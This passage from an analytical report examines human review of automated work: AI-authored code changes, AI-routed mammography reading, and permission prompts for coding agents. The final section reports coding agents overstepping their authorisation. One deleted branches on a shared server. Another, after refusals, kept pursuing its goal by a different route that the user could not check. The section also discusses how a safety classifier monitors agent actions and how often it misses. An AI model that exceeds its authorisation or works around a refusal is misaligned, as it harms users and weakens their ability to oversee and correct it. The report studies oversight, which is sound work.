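Open-source projects show a more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it. The rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024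 to below 30%. These contributors were therefore already getting less review than others before agents were in use.

### What a revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair, because a run of badly broken releases would probably have led to more reverts.

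But engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of writing a fix. They won't revert a security hole nobody has found, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They found that authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, but call this evidence only suggestive.

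Managers also can't infer the reviewers' catch rate from the revert rate. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers stop half of them, so 20 get through. Better AI tools then cut the faulty changes to 25, but overworked reviewers stop only a fifth of those, so 20 still get through. If engineers notice and undo faults as often as before, the revert rate stays the same, and managers who look only at reverts won't see that the catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%.

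### What Amazon required in 2026

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. The Financial Times, drawing on internal emails and briefings, soon reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises that report.

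Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement. In a public statement, it also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Amazon attributed one incident to an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and denied that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. AI's role remains disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting for which Amazon had prepared the document. This account also comes from the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

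NDTV, relying on Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review each change, record it in a documentation and approval tool, and follow automated reliability rules. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports both this temporary rule and Amazon's denial that it required senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. The two are compatible because the reported rule depended on which system a change affected, not on whether the author had used AI or how senior the author was.

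Selecting changes for extra review by the damage they could do is probably better than selecting them by whether AI wrote them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a special check for AI-authored changes would have applied to about nine in ten pull requests by the end of the study. Requiring a second review also doubles the reviewing for every change it covers, so the rule is practical only if it covers a small share of changes.

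More reviewers would not necessarily have prevented the worst of the outages. NDTV reports that the outage of 5 March led to the loss of 6.3 million orders, and that it followed a change someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Only a hold in the deployment system can stop a change that skips approval. None of these accounts gives the number of faulty changes that the extra reviewers stopped.

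### Setting up the queue

Meta's rule named one reviewer but apparently kept the team on the request, so a colleague could still accept the change. This gets a review started without making it depend on one engineer. The approver may therefore not be the person assigned, so an organisation that wants accountability for each item has to record both.

The owner also needs a reason to read carefully. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for Amazon's engineers that emphasises outcomes over the choice of tools. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* quotes the guideline, which describes measures such as the number of code changes and code reviews as "deeply flawed" when they are disconnected from results. A manager who counts completed reviews makes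 reviewers accountable for speed, and accountability for speed did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiments with students.

A cap on each reviewer's queue limits how long changes wait. If a reviewer finishes four changes a day in the order they arrive, a cap of eight keeps the wait to about two days. Rigby and colleagues cite research on the browser project WebKit, which found that reviews took longer when reviewers had longer queues. This is a correlation, and neither Rigby and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested a cap. A cap also doesn't increase how many changes a reviewer can handle. If six changes a day arrive for someone who can review four, the organisation has to decide whether the other two wait elsewhere, go to a different reviewer or proceed without human review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that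 people no longer read.

If only the named reviewer may approve a change, it has to wait when she is away, whereas a team could cover for her. Reviewers at Meta can resign from a review they feel unqualified to do, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the request won't resign from it. The system could pass the change to a named deputy after a fixed time and record the transfer. Sending it back to the whole team would bring back the bystander effect. Meta's experiment did not test reassignment, so the waiting time is a matter of judgement.

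A company's records show who reviewed a change more clearly than who would have reviewed it well, which makes it hard to match changes to expertise. Meta's older software suggested people who had edited the same files, including some who had since moved to other projects. Rigby and colleagues tested a replacement on 82,000 changes in spring 2022. One of its top three suggested reviewers took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%. The most important predictors were how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews the candidate had been assigned. Past work on the same files contributed only about 5% of the model's predictive power. Familiarity with an author may help a reviewer recognise the author's usual mistakes or make the reviewer too trusting, and the test could not distinguish between these effects.

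Knowing the code matters more when AI makes it easy to change unfamiliar code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code, and that most pull requests made this way closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the opposite was true of work done without AI.

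A reviewer who doesn't know the code either may have little to rely on except the automatic tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about overseeing coding agents. The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A company short of reviewers might therefore send changes by outsiders to the people who own the code, even if those changes wait longer.

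## Breast screening where AI decides how many radiologists read

Breast screening programmes have too few radiologists. The programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Europe the standard is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The two radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

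Most of this work goes into mammograms that show no cancer, and double reading still misses many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. A programme that could identify the riskier mammograms could save time by giving only those to a second radiologist. Researchers in a Swedish trial used AI to make this choice, and followed the women long enough to count cancers that screening had not found.

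### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that commercial software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The software's maker had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% of those in the AI group scored 10.

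For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but saw the marks only after turning them on at the end of the reading. They were instructed to recall women with the very highest scores, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists made every final decision.

The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so they couldn't pick the easier cases or the method they preferred.

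| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those doing standard double reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They found one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 in the double-reading group. The trial didn't measure reading time, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

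The arrangement also changed who is responsible for a result. About 92% of the examinations in the AI group scored below 10 and so had only one initial reader. This makes it easier to identify who passed a mammogram as normal, but it also removes a second reader who might have noticed a mistake.

### Interval cancers as a test of missed errors

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, the trial's final analysis, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The counts of interval cancers in the table follow from these rates.

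Interval cancers are the best available test of missed errors because the evidence comes from outside the reading room. When a radiologist passes a cancer as normal, neither she nor her programme can know it at the time. The number of cancers found at screening is a weaker test because it also rises with overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. Appeals against wrong benefit refusals similarly rely on people outside the system to reveal errors, but a growing tumour is much more likely to come to a doctor's attention than a wrong refusal is to reach a judge.

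The measure still includes many cancers that nobody could have caught. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and only 31% showed visible signs of cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists classed 17% as clear misses and 41% as having shown nothing. The measure also leaves out slow-growing tumours that a radiologist overlooks and a colleague finds at the next screening.

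The final analysis tested for non-inferiority and found that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than the set margin of 20%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the Swiss share applied in Sweden, only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers under standard reading were visible on the earlier mammogram. Even halving those misses would have prevented only about 15 interval cancers, too few for this trial to distinguish from chance.

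The AI group had a higher share of its cancers found at screening, 80.5% against 73.8%. The difference was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total, though two randomised groups of this size should have had nearly the same number. Some of the 65 may be chance. Others are probably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, in which case standard reading missed more than the 73.8% suggests. The rest may be overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most associated with overdiagnosis, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones. This favours earlier detection over overdiagnosis as the explanation, but the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths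 from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

The trial gives good evidence that a programme can remove nearly half of its readings without missing many more cancers, and reasonable evidence that it will find some cancers earlier. However, this evidence comes from a single trial of one AI product in one country.

### Rare targets and the prevalence effect

Routing alone cannot explain why radiologists in the AI group found more cancers, because every examination under standard reading already had two readers and routing could only reduce that number. The gain must have come from something else in the AI group, such as the marks on the images, the risk scores or the instruction to recall the highest-risk women.

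Hernström and colleagues gave radiologists the scores partly to create a "beneficial bias", so that they would be more suspicious when reading high-risk examinations and less suspicious when reading low-risk ones. The idea rests on the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The best clinical evidence for the effect is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work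 and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people would be expected to try harder when they believe the patients are real. The researchers could not have run the ideal experiment, in which half of the radiologists' ordinary patients had cancer, because the radiologists would have noticed at once.

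Prevalence seems to affect detection mainly by changing how much evidence people demand. If half of the mammograms in a pile show cancer, a faint shadow is worth reporting. If one in 300 does, the same shadow is almost certainly harmless, so the radiologist passes it and moves on sooner. This habit is sensible in most of life but dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The mechanism also means that raising prevalence doesn't necessarily make anyone better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory session and 20% in ordinary work, although the difference was not statistically significant.

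Routing by risk score raises the prevalence of cancer among the examinations that two radiologists read. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study of the software version used in MASAI, reported that 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If the same shares held in Sweden, the 3,800 examinations with two readers contained about 331 of the AI group's 420 cancers. Nearly 9% of those examinations would then have had cancer, compared with 0.8% of the whole group, so a radiologist has good reason to look hard at an examination with a score of 10.

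By the same estimate, about 0.18% of the examinations with a single reader contained cancer, less than a quarter of the original rate. The prevalence effect should make radiologists miss a larger share of these cancers, and there is no second reader to catch what they miss. The trade-off is worthwhile only because the software puts most cancers in the smaller group, which two radiologists read.

We cannot tell from MASAI how much of its gain came from this change in expectations, because the scores, marks and routing were introduced together. A trial could isolate the effect of the scores by hiding them from half of the radiologists while keeping the routing and marks. MASAI's gain was larger than in two other studies that Hernström and colleagues discuss, one Swedish and one Hungarian, where adding AI to a single human reading raised detection by 4% to 5% over double reading. Those studies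 used different software and introduced the AI at a different stage, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The calculation for the benefit agency's hold in the earlier example assumed that caseworkers would catch half of the errors whether they reviewed risky claims or random ones. If the prevalence effect applies to payroll records as it does to X-rays, they would catch more than half of the errors in risky claims and less than half in random ones, so good routing would help more than the table shows. But the effect may not apply, because reading a claim is not a visual search.

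### A prompt to look again

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every examination, and the AI intervened only when it flagged an examination in which a radiologist had found nothing. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could use either their existing software or a new AI viewer made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the new viewer.

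The viewer tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had what the company calls a safety net. A radiologist first read the images without any marks. If she judged them unsuspicious but the software had given them a very high score, an alert showed her the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion. This is a soft warning because she could dismiss it, but she could not submit a normal reading without seeing it.

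| Stage in the AI-supported group | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 | |
| Score high enough for a prompt | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Prompt shown after a "normal" reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists saw a prompt in fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI-supported group. The prompts were probably useful because they were rare and often right. They also took time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a prompt nor a "normal" tag.

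Eisemann and colleagues probably go too far in writing that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Each examination had a second reader, and one suspicious reading was enough to send it to the consensus conference, so the other radiologist might have caught some of the cancers anyway. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 prompts that radiologists rejected pointed to a real cancer, but follow-up of those women would show this.

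PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, often after seeing whether the software had tagged it as normal. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. This left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

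Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.0 without it. The researchers then gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether they had a "normal" tag. This changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7 and raised the difference from about 8% to 17.6%. The adjustment went in the expected direction, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI reassuringly found almost no difference. But more than half of the 17.6% difference comes from the statistical model, which can correct for a radiologist's reason for choosing a viewer only if it includes that reason. If examinations had been assigned to the groups at random, as in Sweden, the researchers would not have needed to guess at those reasons.

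GEMINI, a British study, used a stricter second check. Two or three senior readers examined the images again when human readers had decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), an article sponsored by the university involved, puts the increase in detection at 10.4%. A new panel has no earlier decision of its own to defend, whereas the prompt in PRAIM asked a radiologist to admit that she might have just been wrong, which she did about half of the time.

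### When the AI is wrong

These results seem hard to reconcile with *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that the EDPS cites. Radiologists in the experiment assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82% and 46%.

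The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. It also measured whether radiologists chose the exact category, though many wrong categories would still lead to the right recall decision. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports Dratsch's view that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce the bias, but the experiment did not test this.

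A University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, tested how a commercial AI product's real mistakes affected readers, compared with reading unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark correctly, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they searched these cases slightly less. When the AI marked something harmless, readers correctly passed 39% of those cases, up from 21% without AI.

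The study was small, with 14 cancers that the AI had missed, and all the readers interpreted the mammograms without AI first. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with AI tools. But the pattern fits Skitka's distinction between omission and commission errors, since a radiologist can examine and reject a false mark but has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer.

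Other evidence suggests that radiologists are fairly good at rejecting false marks. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues' *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the first reader's marks, made by either a colleague or an AI system. They were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI, mainly because they removed its false alarms. Telling them whether a colleague or the AI had read first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, because it produced so many false alarms.

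Radiologists also reject some correct AI marks. In MASAI, they recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores, although they were instructed to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. This kept false alarms down, but they may have missed some cancers. In a British study of 50,000 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators dismissed many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

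The experiments and the trials can both be right because AI errors were much more common in the experiments. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in 28 of the 60 in Nottingham, where the researchers needed enough errors to study. If an AI system leaves 20% of cancers unmarked and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of those, their overall catch rate falls by 6.4 points. They break even if the marks help them catch 8 points more of the other 80%. In MASAI the gains seem to have outweighed the losses, but a software update or a new X-ray machine could change that without the readers noticing.

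### Examinations that nobody reads

Under risk-based routing, a cancer that the software scores too low loses several protections at once. In MASAI, one radiologist read the examination instead of two, the software added no marks if the score was 7 or below, and the radiologist knew from the score that she probably wouldn't find anything. In PRAIM, the median reading time for examinations tagged "normal" was 16 seconds. Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these examinations, while those in the comparison group, who read without the AI viewer, found 25 among 107,164. The comparison group's detection rate was nearly twice as high, but the counts are small and the radiologists had chosen which examinations to read in which viewer.

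Some researchers would stop reading such examinations altogether. Each of the 20 cancers in PRAIM took about 15,000 readings to find, compared with about 310 per cancer in the AI-supported group as a whole. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations and the AI alone cleared the rest. A summary on cancer.fr (2026) gives a 63.6% reduction in workload and a 15.2% rise in detection, but also a 14.8% rise in recalls, which exceeded the study's limit. The prevalence effect would be expected to raise recalls when radiologists see only suspicious cases, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because detection and recalls both stayed stable for women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional type of mammogram.

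A programme that reads low-risk examinations once, or not at all, needs a way to find out what it misses among them. Interval cancers are one measure, but they take two years or more to accumulate. In MASAI, sending a random 5% of the single-read examinations to a second radiologist would have taken little extra work, about 2,400 readings, but by the estimate above those examinations would have contained only about four cancers, some of them invisible. Seeding, which means slipping known cases into the ordinary workflow, would give an answer sooner. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method of seeding could become a routine audit, and a programme that routes by risk score could seed cancers that its own software had scored as low risk.

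## Coding agents that ask a person to approve each command

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. Someone who later reviews the finished code cannot see everything the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

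Many coding agents use permission prompts. The agent proposes a command and pauses, and the command runs only if the user accepts it. In Manual mode, Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

These agents combine item-level approval with a hold, and the reviewer is unusually well placed to judge each command. She set the task, so she knows what it is for, and the files at risk are often her own. But she is also waiting for the work to be done and may face hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue": people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts that appear too often.

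### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

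Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past the classifier in its "auto mode", a second AI model that reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the overlap give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
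| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers would have been a very weak second check, because they refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed. They approved 910 of the dangerous commands, or 86%. Each approval came from an identifiable person, so a company with these records would have had someone to answer for every command the testers let run.

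Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline may not be due to fatigue at all. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

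Nearly all the prompts were harmless, so the prevalence effect found in radiologists could also explain the decline, and tiredness may not be the main cause. A break would help a tired reviewer, but she would still expect the prompts to be harmless.

### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. Skitka's experiments showed that what people have to answer for also matters. A tester may well have felt answerable for finishing the code and treated the prompts as an interruption. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder, which would make 13.6% too generous. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

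Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it sells the product and published the experiment in the article that announced auto mode as the default. Its earlier account is more cautious about the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to approve actions constantly won't do it safely, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

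Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier made wrong overrides in this experiment. In the earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its results don't come from blocking everything.

Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is likely to do more damage.

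Developers' own accounts suggest that the testers' behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. Neither survey provides a catch rate, but their results make it hard to believe that developers read every prompt, even when the code is their own.

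People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. One group had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. It blocked about 60% of the seven that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

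Yan's participants had an easier job. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, had no other work to do, and should have refused seven of the 18 requests, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and had to notice a single bad command among harmless ones. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but treating 13.6% as the limit of what a human reviewer can do would be a mistake.

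### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if most commands were safe. The experiment is much better evidence of careless approval.

The same rate is also poor evidence that users are happy with what they approve. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals, because someone who clicks "allow" for the fiftieth time may just be tired or in a hurry.

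By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (instructions to the operating system) run without an approval prompt. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and interrupting the agent, which they did in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users.

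Loosening the approval settings reduces the share of dangerous commands that reach a reviewer. If half of the dangerous commands never trigger a prompt, reviewers who catch 13.6% of those they see stop only about 7% of the total. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents.

Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. A prompt usually shows the command but not its effect, so a short command that runs a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped these users much unless they had also opened the script. They were like a caseworker who sees the summary line but not the payroll record.

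A second group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action, but felt no less in control than the other participants. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved so many, but some may have felt that they had already been careful when they wrote the rules.

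### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may do so because a plan comes up only once, before any work is done, and describes in ordinary language what the agent will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, observes that plans and displays of proposed edits give users the most information, while the one-line command prompts that are most common in practice give them very little.

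But a plan is also a bigger thing to approve, so it contains more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of individual steps, and their objections to different steps are independent. The chance that they object to something in a plan of 16 steps is then:

**1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%**

Real objections are not independent, and nobody has reported how many steps a typical plan covers. Still, the calculation shows users could reject 39% of plans without examining any step more carefully than they examine a prompt.

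Many rejections probably have nothing to do with errors. A developer may prefer another library, or may remember a requirement only when she sees the plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), seven of the 12 participants using an agent that operates a web browser added personal preferences at the planning stage. Drawing out these preferences is useful, but it means that the rejection rate for plans doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

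One clear advantage of plans is that the user can reject the whole approach. Refusing a command blocks only that command, and the agent still has the same goal. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals.

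Developers seem to like reviewing work in units larger than a single command. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four ways that developers oversee their agents, one of which is planning with them before any work starts.

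Plan approval is weak because the user may approve the plan before the dangerous detail exists. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent listed branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan with the step "delete old branches" would have looked fine, because the mistake was visible only in the command.

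### When the process looks reasonable

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how well people find such mistakes in an agent's record of its work. In the first, users could edit the plan beforehand and had to approve irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The plan to look up the prices and compare them was sound, but ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a youth price it could not find. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

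The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the comparison is only rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable.

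For the third study, the researchers built a display around requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the record of steps. Overall accuracy was 77% with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, and participants who found an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

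These studies were small and dealt with finished web searches, so they don't measure how well developers approve plans for code. They do suggest a danger that a user who has approved a sensible plan will trust the result because of the plan. Approving the plan is a good way to catch a wrong goal or approach, but it can't replace a hold on the few commands that nobody can undo.

Claude Code now works roughly this way. Auto mode is the default in terminal sessions, and the classifier blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible. The agent then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual prompts. Users therefore see far fewer prompts, and those prompts are more likely to matter.

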